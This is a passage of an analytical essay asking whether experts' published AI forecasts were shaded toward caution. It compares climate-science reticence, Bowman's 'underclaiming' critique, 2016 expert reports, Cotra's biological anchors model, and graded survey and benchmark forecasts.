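### The missing number for the ice sheets

The climate modeller James Hansen made a similar charge in 2007, before most of these comparisons existed. In Brysse and colleagues' account, he argued that "scientific reticence" was keeping researchers from explaining the danger of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets breaking up. He described pressure to write papers that didn't "push too far" and were full of caveats. Because the danger lay in the future, nobody could check his argument against an outcome at the time. Two years later he added that scientists feel the fear of crying wolf more immediately than the fear of "fiddling while Rome burns".

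The IPCC's 2007 report may be an example of such reticence. Satellite and field measurements had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models could reproduce. The IPCC considered using rougher methods or presenting its figure as a probable minimum. Instead, it calculated the effects it understood, such as the expansion of warming water, and assumed that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant. This gave a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

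Several authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgment possible with the information they had. They may well be right, and the report did carry a caveat. But a reader who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have been badly misled, even if no author stated a number they disbelieved. Selective silence about AI could mislead readers in the same way.

A critic on the climate science blog RealClimate (2019) was unconvinced by both Hansen and Brysse. The critic thought the ice sheet case showed that scientists prefer quantities they can calculate to judgments they can't, and the ozone case showed that they should state more clearly what a forecast depends on. The critic also found Hansen and Brysse's idea too convenient, because it lets people dismiss any scientist who doubts an exciting doomsday story. Anyone who expects AGI soon can likewise attribute a sceptic's late date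 to fear of ridicule without answering the sceptic's reasons.

### Outside attacks or scientific habit

In a 2010 paper that Brysse and colleagues discuss, William Freudenburg and Violetta Muselli blamed political pressure for scientists' caution. Contrarians in the United States attacked alarming findings much harder than reassuring ones, and the press repeated the attacks. Freudenburg and Muselli argued that scientists responded by taking positions more cautious than the evidence warranted, to prove that they weren't alarmists.

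Brysse and colleagues think the attacks explain only part of the IPCC's low projections, because the IPCC draws its authors from all over the world and the low projections began before many of the attacks. They put more weight on the values of science. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so they ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic claim.

Their best example is a nonpolitical one, the 1980s debate among geologists over whether a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. No industry stood to lose from the answer, yet many specialists resisted the idea, partly because it seemed too sensational. The palaeontologist Dale Russell said his colleagues preferred whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

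A geologist who rejected the meteorite hypothesis for that reason was sincere. Brysse and colleagues use one name for both the fear of attack and the scientific habit of restraint because both push in the same direction. The distinction matters for AI forecasts, since fear of attack leads experts to shade what they report, while habitual restraint makes them sincerely cautious.

Brysse and colleagues are also too quick to dismiss conformity as a cause of low forecasts. The economist Ross Garnaut had suggested that climate scientists don't like to stray far from their colleagues' average. Brysse and colleagues reply that this would scatter errors on both sides of the average, not make them all low. But if the average starts out too low, forecasts that stay close to it will nearly all be too low as well.

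### How far the comparison with AI holds

The evidence from finance suggests a rough test for the same pressure in AI forecasts. Junior analysts had more to lose from a bold forecast than senior analysts did. If junior AI researchers likewise had more to lose from predicting an early date, they should have given later dates than their seniors. The 2016 survey showed no such pattern, but it was confidential, so it would have missed any caution that people show only under their own names.

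Climate science is closer to AI because scientists there were penalised mostly for seeming too dramatic. Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Other scientists did criticise the 2007 sea level figure as too cautious, but nobody vilified its authors as industry had vilified Santer.

IPCC authors have to agree on a text, and Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups favor undramatic conclusions more than individuals do. Surveys of AI researchers collect individual answers, so respondents don't have to agree. The climate evidence may therefore be a better guide to committee reports about AI than to surveys.

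A preference for what can be calculated also has a different effect in AI. It lowered the sea level projections by keeping fast-moving ice out of them. But AI forecasters who relied on calculation, such as Moravec with his hardware trends, tended to predict early dates, while those who relied on a sense of how hard the problem was could easily imagine another century of work.

Politicians, newspapers and the fossil fuel industry attacked climate scientists, who could expect some sympathy from colleagues. But the researchers who accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2 worked in its own field. Disapproval from colleagues may be harder to ignore, since colleagues also review papers and make hiring decisions.

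Critics of AI also had more evidence than critics of NASA's ozone warning. The warning failed because of a warm winter, though the chemistry behind it was sound. Simon's twenty-year forecast failed because he badly misjudged how difficult the problem was, and other researchers went on making the same mistake for decades.

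## Did caution shape research papers and expert reports?

Samuel Bowman, the New York University researcher who had objected to the partial release of GPT-2, came to think that "underclaiming" was common in his own field, natural language processing, which builds programs that work with human language. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses the term for scholarly claims implying that the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are. Such claims can distort forecasts even when a paper gives no dates, because anyone who underrates today's systems will probably expect better systems to arrive later than they will.

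### Old failures and new systems

Bowman's most striking case involves SQuAD, a benchmark in which a program reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote a simple algorithm that added a misleading sentence to each passage. For instance, it might add a sentence about the opening of one bridge to a passage about the opening of another. The added sentences fooled many of the best programs but generally didn't fool people. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much a program's answers overlap with the correct ones.

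| System | Year | Original passages | Altered passages, harder set | Altered passages, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Within two years, errors on the altered passages had fallen by about half. The newer programs benefited from pretraining, in which developers train a program on a large amount of general text before teaching it to answer questions. Yet Bowman found prominent papers from 2020 that cited the 2017 failures as if they described then-current systems. One award-winning paper used them to support a statement about "current deep learning systems" in general.

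Those papers were right that a weakness remained, since XLNet still lost 20 points on the harder set. But ReasoNet had lost 42, so their readers would have thought the problem about twice as large as it was and wouldn't have learned how fast it was shrinking.

Papers that analyse a system's weaknesses also tend to come out long after the system does. Bowman took a random sample of ten such papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference late that year.

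Anyone who reviewed the literature would therefore have compared the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones. The difference could be very large. On a test made up of pronoun puzzles like Michie's example of the city councilmen, BERT did slightly worse than chance when given only a few training examples. DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have used in most of the same experiments, scored 96%.

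The three-year delay could have developed even if nobody had feared being accused of hype, because careful analysis takes time and researchers like to stay with a model in which they know an effect appears.

### An argument about meaning, and tests built around failure

In an influential 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as the relation between language and something outside language. They argued that a program trained only on text has no access to that relation, so training it to predict words "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

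Bowman accepts this conclusion under that definition, but the conclusion doesn't predict how well a program will do at tasks that involve only language. A translation program that learned everything from text could build a detailed internal model of the world, consult it for every sentence and translate very well, but it would still lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

Other papers cited the argument as though it were evidence that language models perform badly. One used it to justify a new training technique, even though the argument would apply equally to a model trained that way, since it would still learn from text alone. Readers who trusted these citations had a theoretical reason to expect language models to stall, whatever they thought about AI winters.

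Some test sets also made models look worse than they were. To build an adversarial test, paid writers try examples on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. A model that answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly would score zero on a test made only from the other 5%, and similar models would also do badly, however capable they are. Even a careful person could score zero on a test built this way from their own answers, because many language questions are debatable and everyone sometimes disagrees with the majority.

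Researchers can use these tests to find weak spots. But Bowman found papers that treated the scores as direct measures of ability, including one that used them to claim that language models ignore negation.

### Why the papers underclaimed

Bowman thought researchers were often overcorrecting for hype, but he also gave a more sympathetic explanation. Systems had repeatedly scored well on popular benchmarks and then turned out to be surprisingly brittle. After enough of these disappointments, he wrote, "it is rational to treat new encouraging results with extreme skepticism". This caution was sincere, but researchers had learned it from failures only a few years old, so it can be explained without any memory of the 1970s or 1980s.

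Peer review comes closer to reputational asymmetry. According to Bowman, reviewers already did a lot to police overclaiming, and most authors had learned to avoid it. He wanted reviewers to apply the same standard to negative claims, even when authors presented them as modesty. If reviewers challenge only inflated claims, an author who is unsure how well a system works is safer underselling it. Bowman's account of peer review is an insider's judgment, and he has no data on what reviewers reject. He also suspected that some researchers might be tempted to stress the limits of harmful systems to discourage companies from using them.

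He proposed that anyone who reports a model's failure should make clear:

- what kind of model failed,
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best current one, and
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. Developers try to preserve what an old model could do and fix what it couldn't, so newer models can probably still do what the old one did and may also succeed where it failed.

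One could reply that overclaiming did more harm. For example, a company that believes an inflated result may harm job applicants by screening them with a biased program. Bowman concedes that hype is still real and harmful, and that it appears in research papers as well as advertising. He cites a prominent 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity, which he says severely overstated the achievement.

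But Bowman doubts that underclaiming protects anyone. A company that sees a program working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it doesn't understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Bowman didn't add up the harm from underclaiming and overclaiming, so he hasn't refuted the claim that overclaiming was worse. He also didn't estimate what share of papers underclaim. He picked most of his examples because he found them misleading, and they show what researchers wrote, while a 2022 survey of language researchers recorded what they believed.

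### Two reports from 2016

Brysse and colleagues suspected that committees favor undramatic conclusions more than individuals do. Two prominent groups reported on AI in the autumn of 2016, a few months after Grace and colleagues confidentially surveyed researchers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was the first report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project based at Stanford University that plans to assess AI every five years for a century. A panel of seventeen considered how AI might affect a typical North American city. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

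The same panel made bold predictions about narrower technology. It expected self-driving transport to be commonplace soon, and described a city in 2030 where traffic jams and parking problems would be obsolete. It is therefore unlikely that the panel's main fear was being accused of hype.

The report contains some evidence of a different worry. The panel warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes would slow AI's development or drive it underground. It called inappropriate regulation "a tragic mistake" and thought misunderstandings about AI could fuel opposition to it. The panel therefore had a motive to reassure the public, but it would also have wanted to do so if it sincerely thought the danger was imaginary.

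Stuart Russell, who wasn't on the panel, was scathing about the remark on superhuman robots. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he wrote that he knew of no earlier case in which serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument for the claim, and he suspected that the main reason for it was "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what its members saw as attacks.

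Russell may have read too much into one clause, since the panel wrote "probably" and was talking about robots from the movies. His explanation is also a guess. At least one panellist, Rodney Brooks, seems to have sincerely expected AGI to take a very long time. Two years later, under his own name, he gave Martin Ford 2200 as his estimate for when it would arrive.

*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the people who ran the study, gives a simpler reason why the report said so little about general intelligence. It says the report concentrated on specialised systems that were already spreading through daily life, while general intelligence was "much further from realization". That explains the choice of subject, but not why the panel added that superhuman robots were probably impossible.

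### The panel of 2009

The Stanford project was modeled on a 2008 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Eric Horvitz, then the association's president, set up that panel and later sat on the committee that oversaw the Stanford study. The panel's interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, gives more of the reasoning.

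The panellists were sceptical of a "coming singularity" and of an intelligence explosion like the one I.J. Good had forecast. One group suggested outreach to explain how unlikely such radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to focus attention on shorter-term problems. Some panellists, though, called for research to define an intelligence explosion better and estimate its likelihood.

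Horvitz and Selman, who led the panel, also wrote that AI scientists openly called the field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace, given hopes and expectations over the years". They linked caution directly to the gap between past hopes and results. They presented the caution as a judgment about the technology and didn't mention any risk to reputations or funding.

Bart Selman later recalled in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the 2009 panel had found warnings about risk from outside AI too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. That reason suggests that fear of ridicule alone had not kept them sceptical, though visible progress may also have made early dates less embarrassing to defend. But the Stanford panel wrote its report after this shift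 and was, if anything, more dismissive than the 2009 panel.

### The White House report

In October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council. In the cover letter, two senior officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, but they expected machines to overtake people on more and more individual tasks.

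The report's reasons, reprinted in the Robotics Law Journal (2016), were that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate existing AI from general AI, and that attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had "made little headway over many decades of research". The report also cited a consensus among private-sector experts, shared by the council's technology committee, that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades".

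The stated reason for caution is again the record of past failure. The forecast also roughly matches what researchers said in confidence that year, when their median estimate gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. "Very unlikely" is a little stronger than that estimate justifies, since someone who holds it may still see a real chance within 20 years. Even so, if officials softened the forecast for public use, they can't have moved it very far from researchers' private opinion.

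Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, suspected that officials had softened the language of the White House OSTP report. The report compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) argued that the right comparison was the evolution of the human brain. He thought the officials knew this and had understated AI's impact "to avoid alarming the public", but his only evidence was his belief that they were too clever not to know.

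Not everyone who worried about advanced AI saw the report as evasive. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate about risk and recommended investment in research on longer-term capabilities. Few groups had more reason than MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, to object to a forecast they thought was too late.

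### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy produced a far more detailed forecast of when AI might become transformative, meaning roughly that it would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was about 2050.

She began by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Better algorithms would reduce that amount each year, while computation would get cheaper and companies would spend more on it. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible when someone can afford the required amount.

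Nobody knew how much computation would be required, so Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. The lowest, based on a single human lifetime, had a median of about 10²⁸ operations. The highest, based on all the animal brains in evolutionary history, had a median of about 10⁴¹. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) concluded that the forecast's premises had held up impressively but that its date was about twenty years too late. Nobody can check the date yet, and some people still think 2050 is reasonable for transformative AI as Cotra defined it. Alexander checked the inputs against data from the research group Epoch. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were fairly close, but she expected algorithms to become about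 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective computation (the amount available multiplied by how efficiently programs use it) to grow 3.6 times a year, when it grew 10.7 times.

Cotra had relied on a study of image recognition, which found that matching a well-known 2012 program took 44 times less computation by 2019, halving the requirement about every 16 months. Later research found that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 matching a 2012 program was an easy task.

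She then slowed the rate further, assuming a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years. She thought the study might overstate progress because researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark, while a transformative system might need advances in several areas at once. She wrote that she had "shade[d]" the figures and that some readers would want to shade them the other way. She stated the adjustment openly and gave no sign of believing a different number, so it isn't shading in this report's sense. She also admitted that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

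A rough calculation shows how much Cotra's adjustment and the study's error each added to her forecast. Alexander puts the total growth needed at about twelve factors of ten. At her rate of 3.6 times a year, that takes about 22 years. At the study's unadjusted rate of about 4.7 times a year, it takes about 18, and at the actual rate, just under 12. Her real model is more complicated because it doesn't assume constant growth. But even if she made the whole adjustment to seem sensible, it would account for only about four of the ten extra years. Most of the rest came from the study, which was the only recent one of its kind that she knew of.

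Some critics object to the method itself. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* points out that nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor. It argues that a method which produces such a figure no longer reflects reality, and that averaging the result with other guesses hides the problem. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the forecast date. The critique still describes the report as the work of thoughtful people acting in good faith, so a critic can think the forecast is badly wrong without suspecting its author of trying to look respectable.

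### The charge of respectability

Yudkowsky suspected something similar, though he mostly criticized Open Philanthropy as an institution. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky 2025) charged that Open Philanthropy had reached late dates through invalid reasoning, let those dates control its funding, and promoted them at the expense of saner views. He invited people who had been there to prove him wrong. He had a stake in the dispute, because MIRI had sought money from Open Philanthropy and staff had told him that Cotra's report represented the views he would have to address.

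Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has made the broader accusation that people around Open Philanthropy played down their worries to avoid looking alarmist. His complaint is mostly about how they described the danger of AI, and he doesn't claim that Cotra privately expected an earlier date.

A comment on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes how a desire for respectability could shape a report without dishonesty. According to the comment, any bureaucracy can commission a 169-page report full of equations and end up assigning it to someone who will "very sincerely" reach a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy. The resulting caution would be sincere, so comparing private and public forecasts couldn't reveal it.

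Cotra's model left room for such an influence. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo changed the inputs in her spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and attributed the change more to further thought and conversation than to events. People can absorb a social norm through conversation, but they can also be persuaded by good arguments.

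Her original date was already about ten years earlier than the median in the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, which suggests she didn't choose it to look respectable to them. Alexander recalls that critics accused the report of trying to build hype, even with a median thirty years away. Still, she could have privately guessed 2040 and drifted toward the consensus, ending up at about 2050, so the early date doesn't rule out caution.

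### What the insiders said

Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, answered Yudkowsky by pointing to his own published forecasts. In 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. By the time he replied, he thought it more likely than not by about 2031. He accepted that his 2021 forecasts might count as bad, but said he knew of very few people whose comparably specific forecasts looked more accurate. He added that even the lower probability had been enough to justify urgent action, and had felt like a bold bet compared with what most people then assumed.

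A researcher whose centre had received Open Philanthropy money remembered asking a staff member for an opinion. The staff member refused because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. That counts against the idea that the organisation set out to impose a late date, though grantees could read the published reports and draw their own conclusions.

Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to include the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. He published the report about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when early dates had become easier to defend. Slow review explains the timing at least as well as the suspicion that Open Philanthropy held the report back. Someone who had worked on the report said that the basic model had existed since December 2021 and that Davidson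 had spent the following year adding features, answering feedback and running checks. By this account, the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT came out.

There is better evidence that concern for reputation affected Open Philanthropy's grants. One commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that staff feared associating with it would hurt their own credibility. The commenter also recalled a grant report in which Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount, partly because of the signal it would send. A funder that worries about how its grants look might also worry about which forecast dates it publishes, but nobody in the exchange gave an example of a changed forecast.

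The closest thing to an example of hidden views is a recollection from 2018, in which another commenter described a private talk by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take early dates seriously but demanded confidentiality. As the commenter remembered it, they feared that if they spoke openly, people would believe them about how important AI was, ignore the danger and rush to build it. The commenter didn't remember them fearing ridicule or another AI winter.

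## Were published expert forecasts too conservative?

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave a date for the Putnam competition that was more than two decades too late. But they also expected a program to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2019, and none had by 2023. The fear of hype can explain low forecasts only if the forecasts were generally low, and the Putnam question can't show that alone because it is one of the worst misses on record.

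### The surveys

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. About a fifth of them, 352, replied. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong views on the future of AI wouldn't be especially likely to answer. Respondents had spent about nine years in the field on average, compared with eleven for a sample of nonrespondents.

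Respondents to the question about HLMI had to leave out tasks where being human is essential, such as serving on a jury, and estimate when HLMI would be possible, whether or not anyone used it.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* ran from June to August 2022 with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. This change seems to have made little difference to the answers.

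| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for the 32 narrower milestones moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and 11 of them moved later.

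*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a separate team's survey of 296 researchers in 2019, the year of GPT-2. Their HLMI forecast didn't differ significantly from the one in 2016. But the team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and their collective date had moved from 2062 to 2076, which suggests that three years of fast progress had made them more cautious.

### Eight milestones

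The best evidence comes from the 32 narrower milestones in the 2016 survey. Each respondent considered only four milestones, and some milestones received as few as 24 answers. Respondents estimated when each milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. A laboratory may demonstrate something well after it became feasible, so comparing forecasts with demonstrations makes the experts look slightly less cautious than they were.

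Each forecast below is the date by which respondents as a group gave the event a 50% chance of happening. The outcomes up to 2023 come from Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), which graded the whole list.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not done by 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | About right |
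| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not done by 2023 | At least 1 year too early |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2025 | 24 years too late |
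| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2026, at least for the proofs | 33 years too late |

The last row needs a qualification. According to Todd, by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. But people had posed these problems, and the 2016 milestone also required a machine to come up with the theorems itself.

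The forecasts for the next ten years were off by a few years, some too early and some too late, while the two for the middle of the century were off by decades. Respondents who named dates gave AI a 10% chance of proving publishable theorems within ten years, so by their own estimate that result was unlikely but not shocking. The Putnam result was more surprising, because they had given it a 10% chance by 2031 and it came six years before that.

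By 2022 researchers had largely corrected the Putnam forecast. Respondents that year who named dates gave AI even odds of matching the best entrants by 2027. But forecasts for the hardest mathematics moved later. In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2050. Todd reports that in December 2024 more than a thousand researchers expected this in about 2054. Less than two years later, AI seems to have solved such a problem.

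Other forecasters predicted more progress in mathematics, but most still predicted too little. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd, who sat on the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and gave himself no credit for that answer. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. After he made the forecast in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". This is a clear case of public scorn for a bold forecast that now looks far better than most, though Schmidt, a business executive, had no academic career to lose.

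### The case that the experts did well

Alexander concluded in 2023 that the same 2016 forecasts were "just right". He counted six milestones that arrived before the median date and six that arrived after it or were overdue. An unbiased group should get about that result, because a median date is equally likely to be too early or too late. Only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the range between the respondents' 10% and 90% dates. He admitted that he would not have guessed in 2016 that AI would be writing history essays by 2023, and doubted that most journalists or technology executives would have either.

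A second scoring supports him. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that the experts had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by February 2023 and that ten had happened. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21 in one version of his analysis and 0.19 in another.

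Levermore then tested whether bolder forecasts would have scored better. Shortening every predicted wait by a third made the score worse, and so did lengthening every wait by half. If a fear of hype had made all the 2016 forecasts too long, shortening them should have improved the score.

This is strong evidence against a general bias in the short-range forecasts, but not enough to judge the long-range ones. Three milestones had median dates in the 2040s or later: the Putnam competition, publishable theorems and a bestselling novel. AI had reached none of them in 2023, so Alexander left them ungraded. It has since matched the best Putnam entrants and proved publishable theorems, both decades before the median dates. Nine other milestones, all with a median date of 2026, were also unresolved when he wrote, and those forecasts could still have proved too early or too late.

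Grading the forecasts also requires judgment. Alexander counted the history essay as done, but Levermore, writing at almost the same time, didn't. Levermore also rounded many probabilities down, which made the experts look more cautious than they were.

### The 2022 respondents

Alexander was much less impressed by the researchers who answered the same questions in 2022. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later.

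The absence of overdue milestones in 2023 means little, because the forecasters' earliest median date was 2024. A fairer test uses the dates by which they gave each milestone a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasters were well calibrated, about one milestone in ten should arrive before its 10% date, which would be about three of the 32, but eight did.

AI had reached some of these milestones before the survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Perhaps they assumed they had misunderstood the question, because nobody would ask about something AI could already do. That can't explain their forecasts for five other milestones, which Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT met. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had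 expected those milestones to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. That is soon enough to interest the audience and late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired. He suspected that respondents forecast milestones in the same way, choosing a wait that sounded sensible for a moderately hard problem. Giving a stock answer of six years would have looked very accurate in 2016 but badly wrong in 2022.

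He tested this by measuring how far each date had moved. Between the two surveys, the dates should have slipped by six years if respondents always predicted the same wait, and not at all if they were tracking a fixed date. The median slip was three years, so respondents seem to have been about halfway between the two.

This fits one part of the fear-of-hype explanation, that researchers may choose a timeline to avoid sounding like a "rosy-eyed optimist", in Alexander's phrase. But Alexander thought that many respondents had no clear opinion to hide. They were specialists in vision programs or robot arms, and some had probably never considered the question before.

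The errors also varied by subject. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the 2016 respondents expected at writing text and code, and slower at playing games and controlling robots. A general reluctance to sound excited should have made the robotics forecasts too late, but they were too early. One could reply that researchers had less reason to be careful about games, because predicting that AI will beat humans at Angry Birds doesn't sound like hype, while predicting that it will prove new theorems does. But researchers who had misjudged which problems were hard would have made the same mistakes.

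### How wording moved the dates

The survey team asked its questions in several ways to check whether the phrasing mattered. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The two formats produced different forecasts, although they should have agreed.

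In the unadjusted medians from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents who named dates gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while those who named probabilities gave it only 30%. The difference was larger in 2023, when respondents who named dates put HLMI 17 years away and those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which question format is more accurate, so AI Impacts averages the results.

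Changing "tasks" to "occupations" had a bigger effect. Some respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons and a few other workers, and then estimated when machines could do all occupations. Their estimates reached even odds at 90 years, compared with 40 years for all tasks. Respondents who were asked for probabilities instead of dates put the chance within 20 years at 10% for all tasks but 0.01% for all occupations.

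Taken literally, the answers contradict each other. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task in 40 years, but expected the automation of AI research, which is one of those tasks, to take 50. Grace and colleagues suggest some possible reasons for the gap, but don't know which is right. For example, thinking through particular jobs may make automation seem harder, or people may hear "occupation" and imagine employers replacing staff.

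The published dates also depend on what kind of curve the analysts fit to each person's three answers and how they then combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

All this makes the HLMI dates poor evidence of whether respondents shaded their forecasts. Someone whose answer moves by 50 years when the wording changes probably has no firm private estimate to shade. Respondents also had a weak sense of what their colleagues thought, which makes it hard to stay close to a consensus. Their dates varied enormously, yet in 2023 only 10% believed that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher.

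The wording of the question also affects the forecasts for some milestones. Respondents who named dates expected good history essays in 2023, so Alexander called that forecast exactly right. Combining both question formats moves the date to 2026, which is three years too late. The Putnam forecast barely changes, at 35 years one way and 33.8 the other. The questionnaire may therefore explain an error of two or three years, but not one of 24 years.

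### Benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade because the result is a number. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and forecasters with good records are given more weight. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

Open Philanthropy published an analysis of where each result fell within the range Metaculus had predicted. The results were spread evenly across the range, as they should be if forecasts are unbiased, but the even spread hid opposite errors. Metaculus had predicted too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

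The benchmark errors are probably more relevant than the errors about computing and paper counts. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations rather than for training AI, and the number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Even so, the overall result shows that AI forecasters aren't always cautious, because they can underestimate what the systems will do while overestimating the activity around them.

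Epoch AI reviewed a later set of predictions by 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for no more than five years. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in Grace's surveys did.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
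| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

While the survey was under way, OpenAI's new o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to about 72%, so some respondents started from higher numbers than the table shows. The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents thought that companies would be reluctant to publish a high score because it would suggest that their models could help with cyberattacks.

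Among these forecasters, those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 generally predicted higher scores for the next year than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

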